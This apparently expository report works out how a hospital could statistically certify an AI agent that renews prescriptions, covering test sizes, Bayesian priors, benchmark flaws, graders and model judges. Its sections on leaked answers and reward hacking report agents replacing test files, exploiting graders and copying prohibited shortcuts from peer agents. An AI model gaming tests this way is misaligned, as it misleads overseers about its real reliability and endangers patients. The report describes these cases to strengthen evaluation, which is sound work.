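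*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for predicting how long a system will keep running without failure. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, they should put the probability that it survives a further time t at t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so after 30 days' worth of clean test runs, the hospital has about even odds of another 30 days without a harmful error. For a 95% chance of 30 error-free days, it would need 19 months' worth of clean runs, or about 570,000.

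The 29,956 clean runs give 95% confidence that the failure rate is within the limit, but even an agent just within the limit would probably make a harmful error within a month.

A developer might try to get around this problem by pointing to the trend during debugging, as failures become rarer with each repair. Littlewood and Strigini show that this trend flattens because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and removing them helps less. After 40 failures in tests of one command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Butler and Finelli extended the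 debugging trends of six programs to aviation's target and estimated that the last bug alone would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

Another way is to combine systems. If the agent makes a harmful error on 1 request in 1,000, and a second model checking its work misses 1 bad renewal in 10, multiplying the two gives 1 in 10,000. But the multiplication is valid only if the agent's errors are no harder for the second model to catch than the errors used to test it. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written versions of a program fail together less often than one version fails alone, but the gain is much smaller than multiplication suggests, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. It is safer to test the agent and its checker together as one configuration.

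Engineers often cite these arguments to support a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per request. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had set no such limit and that what testing can show depends on the system and the testing budget. They added that cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With such tests, much of the remaining doubt is about whether the simulator is realistic and the grader is right. I think this is the correct reading of the 1993 papers for the hospital, because a well-funded test could verify the hospital's limit on failures, even though it could not come close to verifying a rate of one in a billion.

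### Using what is already known

Before testing, the hospital may know that earlier versions of the agent worked well, or that the developer is careful. The assessor can use such knowledge through Bayesian statistics, starting with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and updating it with the test results. A strong prior can greatly reduce the number of runs needed, but few people can honestly write down a complete distribution, and a developer has an incentive to choose one that favors the agent.

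Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor state a partial belief instead of a full prior. In the example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the assessor might be 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one least favorable to the claim.

Suppose the hospital is 80% confident, before testing, that the agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. In the worst case, that 80% sits exactly at 1 in 100,000 and the other 20% sits just above the limit of 1 in 10,000. Clean runs gradually make the worse possibility less likely. After n clean runs, the confidence that the agent meets its limit is at least:

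> 0.8 × (1 − 0.00001)^n ÷ [0.8 × (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.2 × (1 − 0.0001)^n]

Confidence reaches 95% after about 17,300 runs, compared with 29,956 under the failure-free rule. The hospital would need about 8,300 runs if it started from 90% confidence and about 32,700 if it started from 50%, which is more than if it had ignored its prior belief.

The belief also has to be stronger than the claim. If the hospital is 80% confident only that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the worst prior puts 80% of its weight at that limit and 20% just above it. The hospital can't distinguish those two rates with any number of clean runs, so its confidence stays at 80%.

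Failures make the method harder to use. The original versions were for systems such as nuclear protection software, whose tests are expected to show no failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) extended the method because AI systems do fail in operation. In the hospital's example, after a single failure, the worst-case prior could put the favorable 80% at a failure rate of zero, which the failure has disproved. The assessor would have to make a further assumption, such as a lowest plausible failure rate.

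Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues take a related approach to language models. They compute results for a set of priors and report the range, which shows how much the conclusion depends on the assessor's opinion.

The initial 80% is the weak point because it is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a development method by its record. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Three earlier versions that all achieved a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would therefore justify 80% confidence in the next. But showing that each of them did so would have taken about 300,000 clean runs, or ten months of the hospital's requests. The record also counts only if the new version resembles the old ones.

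A widely used agent may have that record from other hospitals. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent extensions that apply evidence gathered before a change to the changed system, assuming the change was an improvement. I am wary of that assumption for language models, since a new model can be better on average but worse at reading one kind of note.

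### What certification attempts have achieved

Attempts so far have reached much lower levels than the hospital needs. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) presents a method for testers who can send questions to an AI system but can't see inside it. The tester asks each question ten times, groups equivalent answers and keeps the most frequent answer. For a set of questions with known acceptable answers, the tester counts how often the most frequent answer is acceptable and divides by the number of questions plus one. The result, called the "reliability level", ranged from 66.5% to 96.8% across five public benchmarks and five models.

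These levels are best estimates, and Mouzouni calculates that they are too high almost as often as too low. A certifier should use the 95% lower bounds, which are 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points lower. The 96.8% level becomes 95.3%, and even that depends on GPT-4.1 grading its own answers without a reference answer. The largest drop, from 69.9% to 61.4%, was on a coding benchmark with only 82 questions for calibration.

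No calibration set had more than 500 questions. A perfect score on 500 would still be consistent with a failure rate of 0.6%, which is 60 times the hospital's limit. The systems also answered single questions rather than carrying out multi-step tasks, so despite the paper's title, the results aren't evidence about agents.

The reliability level applies to the most frequent of ten answers, not to a single run. Taking the most frequent answer can correct errors that vary from run to run, but not errors the agent makes consistently on particular cases. On school math problems, GPT-4.1's error rate fell from 6.4% with one answer to 4.6% with ten, and another ten answers made no difference. On multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it fell only from 21.2% to 20.4%. A hospital could have its agent draft each renewal ten times and issue the most common version, but it would pay for ten runs and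 still give the wrong dose whenever the agent consistently misread the record.

In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to certify which action works best after an agent has failed partway through a task. The options included trying again, checking the work and handing it to another agent. In simulations where the best action led by 40 percentage points, 128 runs per action certified it 97.9% of the time. With a lead of 6 points, even 512 runs per action certified it less than 0.1% of the time.

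Under their formula, with three actions and 95% confidence, an observed lead of 10 points is convincing only after about 960 runs per action, and a lead of 5 points only after about 3,800. Halving the lead quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula doesn't account for how high the success rates are, so a more specialized test could need fewer runs, but small differences would still take many runs to confirm.

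With few runs, checking only whether repeated tests pick the same winner can be badly misleading. Xu and colleagues repeatedly tested one model on 12 tasks that an agent had already failed. The tests agreed on the best action 85.4% of the time, although recovery succeeded only 1.4% of the time. In every case where they agreed, all the actions had failed and so tied for first place.

Running two agents on the same tasks reduces the number of trials needed to compare them, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on 104 banking support tasks. The success rates had standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points, but the standard error of the 14.5-point improvement was only 1.2. The hospital can use this method to choose between two versions, but the method doesn't help with the claim itself, which concerns one agent's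 failure rate.

### Extrapolating from 50% success to 99%

A shortcut would be to measure an agent on tasks that it often fails, which takes few runs, and calculate how it would do on easier ones. METR's data could be used for this. METR estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, measuring length by how long a person needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model fitted the results of METR's first study about as well as METR's own curve. The model assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human time. The chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by the 50% length, which is the agent's half-life.

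Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The length at which an agent succeeds with probability q is its half-life multiplied by ln(q) ÷ ln(0.5). An agent therefore succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, succeeds 50% of the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered that close enough to the predicted third, given the noise.

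To succeed on 9,999 requests in 10,000, the hospital's agent would need a half-life about 6,900 times as long as a renewal. If a person takes three minutes over each renewal, that is about 350 hours. A developer whose agent had that half-life might be tempted to skip the 29,956 runs.

Later evidence counts against the shortcut. Zhao reports that Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate". The hazard appears to fall as a task goes on. Hamilton, whom Zhao also cites, fitted a Weibull curve, which generalizes Ord's model by adding a shape parameter. A shape of 1 means a constant hazard, and lower values mean a falling one. The best models had shapes between 0.6 and 0.9.

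That difference has a large effect at high success rates. If the hazard is highest at the start, shortening a task removes its safest minutes and leaves the riskiest. The table gives the task length at each success rate as a fraction of the 50% length. The log-logistic curve is the kind METR fits, with its slope set so that the 80% length is exactly a quarter of the 50% length.

| Curve | 80% success | 99% success | 99.99% success |
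|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1/3 | 1/69 | 1/6,900 |
| Log-logistic | 1/4 | 1/99 | 1/9,999 |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 1/3.5 | 1/110 | 1/18,500 |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1/6.6 | 1/1,160 | 1/2,500,000 |

Three of these curves would be hard to tell apart at 80%, but at 99.99% they differ by a factor of almost three. With a shape of 0.6, the agent with a half-life of 350 hours would succeed on 9,999 tasks in 10,000 only if the tasks took a person half a second or less.

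The hazard may fall less than it appears to. Ord warned in a footnote to his original paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, would produce the same pattern, because the long tasks that an agent completes tend to be the easy ones. Zhao proves that, for a broad class of curves, success rates at different task lengths are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard, but fitting a single curve to all of them gave a shape of 0.53.

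Repeated runs can separate the explanations only under further assumptions, one of which is that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this with two open models on an artificial task whose steps a program could check. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps both versions shared. So a long task may not behave like a series of short ones, and results on long tasks are a poor guide to results on short ones such as renewals.

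The hospital could still use the constant-hazard model to screen out weak candidates, because it is the most favorable curve in the table at high success rates. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would reach 99.99% only on tasks that take a person about five seconds. Even that holds only if renewals resemble METR's tasks, which were mainly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. To confirm a 99% success rate at a single task length, METR would need 299 runs without a failure, each on a different task of that length, but the suite that Ord analyzed had 170 tasks across all lengths.

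## Choosing and grading the test tasks, and where benchmarks fall short

A clean run counts toward the 29,956 only if the request resembles those the agent will receive in use and the grader would have caught a harmful error. Public benchmarks have fallen short on both conditions, often by margins far larger than the failure rate the hospital wants to measure. The hospital should check its own test for the same problems.

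### Drawing requests from the hospital's records

The hospital's log grows by about 365,000 renewal requests a year. A random draw should give every request the same chance of selection, including misspelled requests, duplicates, and those where a pharmacist gave up and phoned the doctor. The log should cover a full year, since a single month would miss seasonal changes.

Each request needs the patient's record as it stood when the request arrived, because today's record also contains the prescription the pharmacist later issued, and an agent could copy it.

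Requests from one patient tend to succeed or fail together, so the test should use only one request per patient. If patients renew every 90 days, 1,000 requests a day come from about 90,000 patients, which is enough. But giving every patient an equal chance of selection would underrepresent requests from patients on many medicines, who probably send more of them. The tester should instead select patients with probability proportional to the number of requests they sent, then pick one request at random from each selected patient.

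Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that swapping test requests with future ones would change none of the probabilities. Mouzouni's black-box certificates also depend on it. If the mix of requests has shifted in a known way, the tester can weight each test task by its kind's share of requests in use divided by its share in the test. Suppose half the test requests came from patients on many medicines, whose requests make up only 5% of the hospital's total. With the failure rates assumed earlier (1 in 1,000 for these patients and 1 in 100,000 for the rest), the unweighted result would be about 1 harmful error in 2,000. Weighting would correct this to about 1 in 17,000. But weighting can't correct for a kind of request that the test left out, and the failure-free rule no longer applies directly to a weighted test.

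### The sealed test set

Before refinement begins, the hospital should set aside the requests for the final test and keep them where neither the developer nor the agent can read them. If the agent has already practiced on a request, success may show only that it can handle that request again.

Refinement also selects for luck, because it means trying many versions and keeping those that score best. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a loop of this kind to improve a system that writes graders for agent tasks. Before the loop started, they split each benchmark's tasks into a set for fitting, a set for deciding which edits to keep, and a test set. They kept four edits in 32 rounds. If the hospital gave 32 versions, each exactly at its limit, one attempt at the final test, the probability that at least one passed could be as high as 81%, compared with 5% for a single version.

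In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) followed a strict version of this procedure. They kept all attempts at a task in the same part of the data, fixed the split with a random seed declared in advance, and read the test part once for each configuration. The hospital would split by patient, so that a patient's January and April renewals are either both in the refinement set or both in the final test.

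A sealed set can't be reused after a failed final test, because the developer will want to see what went wrong and fix it. Three sets of 29,956 patients would take up nearly all of the 90,000, leaving almost none for refinement. The developer should therefore test the agent on other requests first, until it passes comfortably. If an outside company runs the model, the sealed requests leave the hospital the first time the agent works on them, so the contract should forbid the company to keep them.

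### A task mix that rewards doing nothing

Few public benchmarks meet these conditions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up a checklist around two requirements, task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Outcome validity means that a pass from the grader indicates actual success. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

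One of the ten was τ-bench, the customer service benchmark described earlier. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the rules, and the correct response is to leave the database alone. These make up 38% of the airline tasks but only 6% of the retail tasks. A program that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o, and 6% on the retail tasks.

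Before testing the real agent, the hospital should likewise test one dummy agent that does nothing and another that refers every request to a pharmacist. If either does well on all three limits, the test is flawed.

### Leaked answers

A benchmark measures skill only if the agent can't look up the answers. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where agents did look them up. Agents taking cybersecurity tests found solutions on blogs. Web-browsing agents went to the site that hosted the benchmark's data. Coding agents read the project's later history, which contained the fix they were supposed to work out.

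Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing a single job, because it could access the test files and replace them.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) released 112 of its 544 questions and kept the other 432 private. That protects against questions turning up in training data, but it doesn't stop an agent from finding answers inside the test environment. The hospital is more exposed to that risk because its records are full of past prescriptions. Someone should search the test logs for any file or table that would have revealed the answer.

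### Faulty answer keys

Rabanser and colleagues relied on a 2025 audit by Cuadron and others to choose their tasks. The audit found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) shows how such errors affect a score. The table gives results for one GPT-4o agent.

| Airline tasks included | Pass^1 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.6% | 18.0% |
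| Without tasks whose answer key is wrong | 49.4% | 26.5% |
| Also without tasks whose user instructions are wrong | 52.3% | 29.0% |

Kirgis and colleagues likewise found that errors and ambiguities in these tasks had hidden nearly half of what leading agents could do, as measured by pass^5. Wrong answer keys also distort other measures, such as calibration. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that is confident in a correct answer will look overconfident if the answer is marked wrong. In their comparison, calibration improved noticeably after they removed the faulty tasks.

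Expert review reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. The review of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, was unusually thorough. According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and discarded 68.3% of them. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder, but a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong solutions. Tasks can also stop working as a benchmark ages. In the browser section of OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, 13 of 46 tasks no longer worked because websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

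The hospital's limit leaves almost no room for such errors. If 1 in 10,000 answers in its key were wrong, a perfect agent would have a 95% chance of disagreeing with the key at least once in 29,956 runs and so failing the test. The pharmacists therefore have to review every apparent failure by hand. But reviewing only the failures favors the agent, because it corrects right answers that were marked wrong without catching wrong answers that were marked right. Kelly and colleagues had a second model check the answers their grader had marked wrong, and about 3% looked defensible. That check can't show how many wrong answers the grader had passed. The hospital should also have pharmacists review a random sample of the passes, without telling them which cases passed.

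### Passing without doing the task

Some agents raise their scores by exploiting the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a single exploit scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other well-known benchmarks without solving any tasks. Each grader ran in an environment the agent could alter and accepted whatever result was returned.

Agents can also learn reward hacking from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Agents could pass only by taking a shortcut that the instructions prohibited.

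Among agents that saw a teammate's shortcut marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all cheats but left them in the shared record, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The results varied widely by model and by problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, and on a second problem none of the agents in the networks cheated. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the study doesn't show how often cheating starts by itself in real use.

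It does show that testing one agent alone can miss behavior that appears when agents see each other's work. If the hospital plans to run a hundred copies that share notes, it has to test them sharing notes. The hospital's claim avoids this problem by requiring each request to start with an empty memory, as long as the copies can't read one another's work through the patient records. Vaid's setup also shows another danger of faulty answer keys. If honest work can't pass a task, only agents that cheat will score on it, and a developer who keeps the highest-scoring version will be selecting for cheating.

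Better task design can remove known shortcuts, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that designers can't foresee all of them and that evaluators need to read the agents' logs. They are probably right, and reading logs costs much less than new test runs.

### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best agents all score so close to 100% that their scores barely differ. The small differences that remain may reflect luck or faulty tasks more than skill. On SWE-bench Verified, the 26 tasks whose tests accepted wrong solutions are 5.2% of the total, so a two-point lead there would be weak evidence of greater skill.

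Humanity's First Exam is an attempt to measure the unreliability that saturated scores hide. Its questions are simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues arranged them in 136 families of four close variants and tested 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then asked how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four variants four times. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure.

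The models' scores differ more on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families.

Some drop in score is inevitable when a model must succeed on sixteen tries in a row. With a single-try score of 97.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed about 70% of families if its errors had fallen at random across all questions. It passed 92.4%, so its failures were concentrated in a small number of questions, as with the patchy agent described earlier. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

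These percentages are not failure rates for everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and the models answered in one step without tools. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, which matters much more to the hospital if its agent reads scanned prescriptions than if it reads typed ones. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than the best models on a single try, but nobody tested how consistent those people were.

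### Checking the end state

The most dependable grader for an agent that acts on a database is usually a program that compares the database before and after the run. When the comparison conflicts with the transcript, Zhang and colleagues go by the comparison, because an agent can claim to have canceled a booking when it hasn't.

Such a program can still be wrong in several ways. Zhu and colleagues recommend that it accept every correct result, check for changes that should not have happened, and not pass an agent for a trivial action. In the hospital's case, the program would have to accept an equivalent generic medicine and detect whether an agent that issued the right prescription also altered another patient's record. A program can also test for a sign of success instead of success itself. In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, one check looked for a certain command in a log without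 confirming that the command had run, which inflated performance by 32.5%.

The grader needs its own test before anyone relies on it. Zhang and colleagues tested official benchmark graders on attempts whose correct verdicts they already knew. For the customer service tasks, these included a run that did nothing and a run with its last database change removed. On some benchmarks, they also ran the grader three times to see whether its verdicts agreed, and deleted its checks one at a time to see whether any of the prepared attempts would reveal the missing check. These tests would all be easy to copy for renewals.

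The main purpose of *Veritas* is to have a model write the grading programs. On a newer version of τ-bench, the programs' agreement with the official verdicts was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On Terminal-Bench, whose tasks involve working at a command line, it was 0.47. The generated graders erred mainly by rejecting correct work, which is safer for a certifier than accepting incorrect work. The hospital should still treat a generated grader as a draft for a pharmacist and a programmer to check.

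A comparison of databases can't show how the agent reached the result. It would pass an airline agent that skipped the identity check but happened to be talking to the right person. To check whether the agent followed rules about conduct, a person or a model has to read the transcript. A database comparison also can't judge quality beyond what the programmer specified. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would have rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests.

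### People as graders

Human judgment is the usual standard for evaluating transcripts, but the result depends on what the raters see and what question they answer. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people independently rated 150 customer service conversations for satisfaction, without knowing which agent had produced them. The raters agreed well with each other, but in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfactory, the agent had failed the customer's task. The failure rate across the whole sample was 57.3%, so the ratings carried essentially no information about success.

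The problem was the question, and a model judge did better when it was told to consider whether the task was resolved and could see the agent's database actions. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2% had failed overall, compared with 20.0% of those the judge accepted. A patient's thanks to the hospital's agent are not evidence that the dose was right. The pharmacist who grades a run needs the patient's record, the prescription actually issued and a written definition of a harmful error.

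Even then, pharmacists will miss some errors, particularly after hours of seeing correct renewals. The hospital can measure how often by slipping known errors into the renewals they review.

### Model judges

Grading 29,956 runs would take a pharmacist about 1,000 hours, so the hospital will be tempted to use a language model instead. Mouzouni tested a common arrangement in which GPT-4.1 read a question and one answer, then approved or rejected that answer without a reference answer to compare it with. GPT-4.1 approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers, depending on the case. The table shows five of the eight cases.

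| Model that answered | Task | Verdicts that were correct | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | School math | 93% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | Writing code | 61% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | Multiple choice, 57 subjects | 81% | 86% |
| Mistral Small | Multiple choice, 57 subjects | 84% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Multiple choice, 57 subjects | 84% | 38% |

In the first row, the judge was right 93% of the time but still approved nearly all of the errors. GPT-4.1 got only 32 of the 500 math problems wrong, so a judge that approved every answer would have been right about 94% of the time. The 94% in the last column is imprecise because it is based on only those 32 errors. A judge's overall accuracy becomes less informative as the agent improves. If an agent fails once in 10,000 runs, a judge that approves every run is right 99.99% of the time. The certifier should therefore check what share of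 real errors the judge catches.

Asking the judge repeatedly doesn't help much, because it tends to make the same mistake each time. On a movie recommendation task, a majority vote over as many as 20 calls moved the approval rate only from 73.6% to 72.8%.

The effect on the hospital's claim is simple to calculate. If the grader misses a share m of harmful errors, an agent with failure rate p appears to fail at a rate of only p × (1 − m). The failure-free rule then becomes:

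> n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p × (1 − m))

| Harmful errors the grader misses | Clean runs needed | What 29,956 clean runs would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,956 | Rates above 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 33,300 | Rates above 1 in 9,000 |
| 38% | About 48,300 | Rates above 1 in 6,200 |
| 94% | About 499,000 | Rates above 1 in 600 |

The hospital needs three more days' worth of requests if its grader misses 10% of errors, and would need 16 months' worth in total if the grader misses 94%. If it used the second grader and still stopped at 29,956 requests, it could approve an agent that makes a harmful error more than once a day. These miss rates come from single questions, some of them about code that the grader could not run. A grader of prescriptions might do much better or worse, so the hospital has to measure its own grader's miss rate.

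### Correcting for the judge's errors

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, combine a large number of verdicts from a model judge with a small sample graded by people. The human sample gives two estimates. One is d, the share of failures that the judge flags, and the other is f, the share of good runs that it flags by mistake. If the agent's failure rate is exactly at the limit L, the judge should flag this share of all runs:

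> t = f + (d − f) × L

The agent passes only if the judge flags clearly fewer than that. The required margin, at 95% confidence, is 1.645 times the square root of:

> t(1 − t) ÷ n + L² × d(1 − d) ÷ a + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f) ÷ b

Here n is the number of runs the judge graded, and a and b are the numbers of failures and good runs in the human-graded sample. The first term accounts for sampling error in the runs the judge graded, and the other two account for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy.

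The hospital could try this on its limit of 1 needless referral in 10 requests. Suppose pharmacists grade 500 runs and find 40 needless referrals, and the judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the other runs. The judge then grades 10,000 more runs. It would flag 13.5% of them if the agent were exactly at the limit. After subtracting the margin, the agent passes if the judge flags fewer than 11.7%, which corresponds to a true needless referral rate of 7.9%. A test using only the 500 human grades would set the threshold at 7.8%, so the 10,000 extra verdicts add almost nothing.

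This is because the hospital doesn't know d and f exactly. If it did, the line would be at 9.3%. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap. A better judge narrows the gap. With 1% false flags instead of 5%, the line moves to 8.7%, and the judge becomes worth having.

The method doesn't work for harmful errors. Suppose the judge catches 90% of them and mistakenly flags 1% of good renewals. It would then flag 1.0000% of a perfect agent's runs and 1.0089% of the runs of an agent exactly at the limit. With 1,000 good renewals in the human sample, the margin is about half a percentage point, so an agent would pass only if the judge flagged fewer than 0.49% of its runs. Even a perfect agent would fail, which is the right result because the evidence is too weak to show that it meets the limit. Giving a perfect agent an even chance of passing would take a human sample of about 3.4 million,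 over 100 times as many as the pharmacists would have to grade without a judge. It would also be hard to estimate d, because 1,000 random runs of a good agent will probably contain no harmful errors.

Gan and colleagues let the judge decide only the cases where it has proved reliable. The judge scores each run, rejects those below one threshold and accepts those above a higher one, and people decide the rest. The procedure searches for thresholds that keep the judge's error rate within a set limit.

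Repeated attempts at the same task make this harder because their results are not independent. On one set of web tasks, a standard certificate that treated all runs as independent allowed the judge to take over 98% of the work. When the researchers redrew the tasks at random, the judge exceeded its error budget in 17.5% of the draws, rather than the promised 5%. Their method redraws whole tasks with all their attempts, recalculates the error rate each time, and accepts a threshold only if nearly all of the draws stay within the budget.

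With an error budget of 10%, their trained judge could take over 30% of the work on customer service tasks and 59% on live web tasks. It could take over none of the work on two other sets. One had only 13 test tasks, which was too few. The other consisted of software repairs where hidden tests decided the outcome and the transcript gave no sign of it. Four of the six leading-model setups they tried as judges certified nothing on any set.

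Those percentages are for rejecting failed runs, which is useful when agents fail often, but the hospital's agent hardly ever fails. With a 10% error budget, at least nine in ten rejected runs must be real failures. If the agent fails once in 10,000 runs, the judge could therefore reject at most about 1 run in 9,000. To let the judge accept runs on its own, the hospital would need an error budget below 1 in 10,000, and proving that the judge stays within it would again take about 30,000 human grades.

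The hospital would do better with a simpler scheme, in which a pharmacist reviews every renewal the judge flags. At 1% false flags, that means reviewing about 300 renewals, which takes about ten hours. The hospital then needs to know only the judge's miss rate, which it can measure by planting errors in correct renewals. If the judge catches all of 299 planted errors, the hospital can take the miss rate to be at most 1%, and the agent then needs about 30,300 clean runs to pass. The risk of wrongly approving a bad agent stays below 5%, because approval requires passing both tests. A judge that misses more than 1% of errors would fail the first test at least 95% of the time. If the judge misses 1% or less, an agent over the error limit would fail the second test at least 95% of the time.

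The weak point is that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, as Mouzouni's figures suggest. On the same set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 approved 38% of GPT-4.1-nano's wrong answers but 86% of its own. This may be because a stronger model gets only the harder questions wrong, or because a judge shares the blind spots of the model it came from. Either way, the hospital should avoid judging an agent with the same model that runs it. It should also base the planted errors on mistakes the agent made during refinement, not only on obvious ones such as a tenfold dose.

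### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still the cheapest way to find out that an agent isn't good enough. If an agent is within the hospital's limit, the chance that it makes any harmful errors in 100 typical renewals is at most 1%. One confirmed harmful error in a 100-task prescription benchmark is therefore strong evidence that the agent exceeds the limit, provided the tasks are no harder than the hospital's own. To confirm the error, someone has to read the log of the failed run, in case the fault lies in the task or the answer key. By contrast, 100 runs without a harmful error rule out only failure rates above 3%.

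They are also repeatable, so a developer can run the same tasks after every change and quickly notice if something has broken. And they can rank agents well. Bodhwani and colleagues studied an automatic test in which one model plays the customer and another grades, at a cost of a few cents per conversation. Across 25 agent configurations from six providers, its ranking correlated at 0.94 with one based mainly on database checks. When two agents' success rates were far apart, it ranked the worse one higher less than 1% of the time.

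When two agents' rates were within ten points of each other, the benchmark ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time. A hospital comparing twenty agents could reasonably use a benchmark to discard most of them. To choose among the last few, it should run them all on the same few thousand requests from its own log, none of them from the sealed set.

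## Refining the agent offline in a realistic environment

The first version of the hospital's agent will almost certainly make more than 1 harmful error in 10,000 requests. Its developer can improve it in two ways. In offline refinement, the developer runs the agent on practice requests away from live use, changes it, and freezes it before release. In online adaptation, the agent keeps changing its own instructions, memory or weights during live use. Offline refinement is better for mission-critical work, but much of the predictability people hope to get from it comes from freezing the agent and from the final test.

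### The argument for refining offline

*Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) devotes one part to how agents improve themselves. VC Unfiltered, an investors' newsletter with a series based on the survey, compares online and offline improvement. Online adaptation lets an agent respond at once to new situations, but noisy or misleading feedback can make the agent worse. Offline improvement is slower and more controlled, and it lets developers find failures before releasing the agent to real users. The newsletter concludes that the most effective systems combine both approaches. It doesn't discuss mission-critical work, but the argument for offline improvement gets stronger when mistakes have serious consequences.

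Working offline, the developer can test each change before anyone depends on it. An agent that learns online tests new behavior on patients. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies this situation, in which an agent meets each task only once, its actions have lasting effects, and a retry may be impossible. Offline, the developer can give the same renewal to a hundred versions of the agent and keep only the best.

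Second, refining the agent offline prevents noisy live feedback from changing its behavior. Suppose several patients notice that a generic medicine has a different color and complain that they got the wrong pills. An agent that learns from live complaints might stop issuing that generic. Offline feedback can be wrong too, but a pharmacist has time to notice the error before it affects the agent's behavior. For the same reason, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, advises its customers that changes should be "validated before deployed, not modified at runtime".

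The third reason, probably the strongest, is that the frozen agent is the one the hospital tested. An agent that rewrites its memory after every request becomes a new configuration each time, so 29,956 clean runs would be one run each of 29,956 configurations. The hospital could try to certify the learning process instead, but it would then need a great many trials, each starting from a fresh copy of the agent and running through a stream of requests, perhaps a month's worth.

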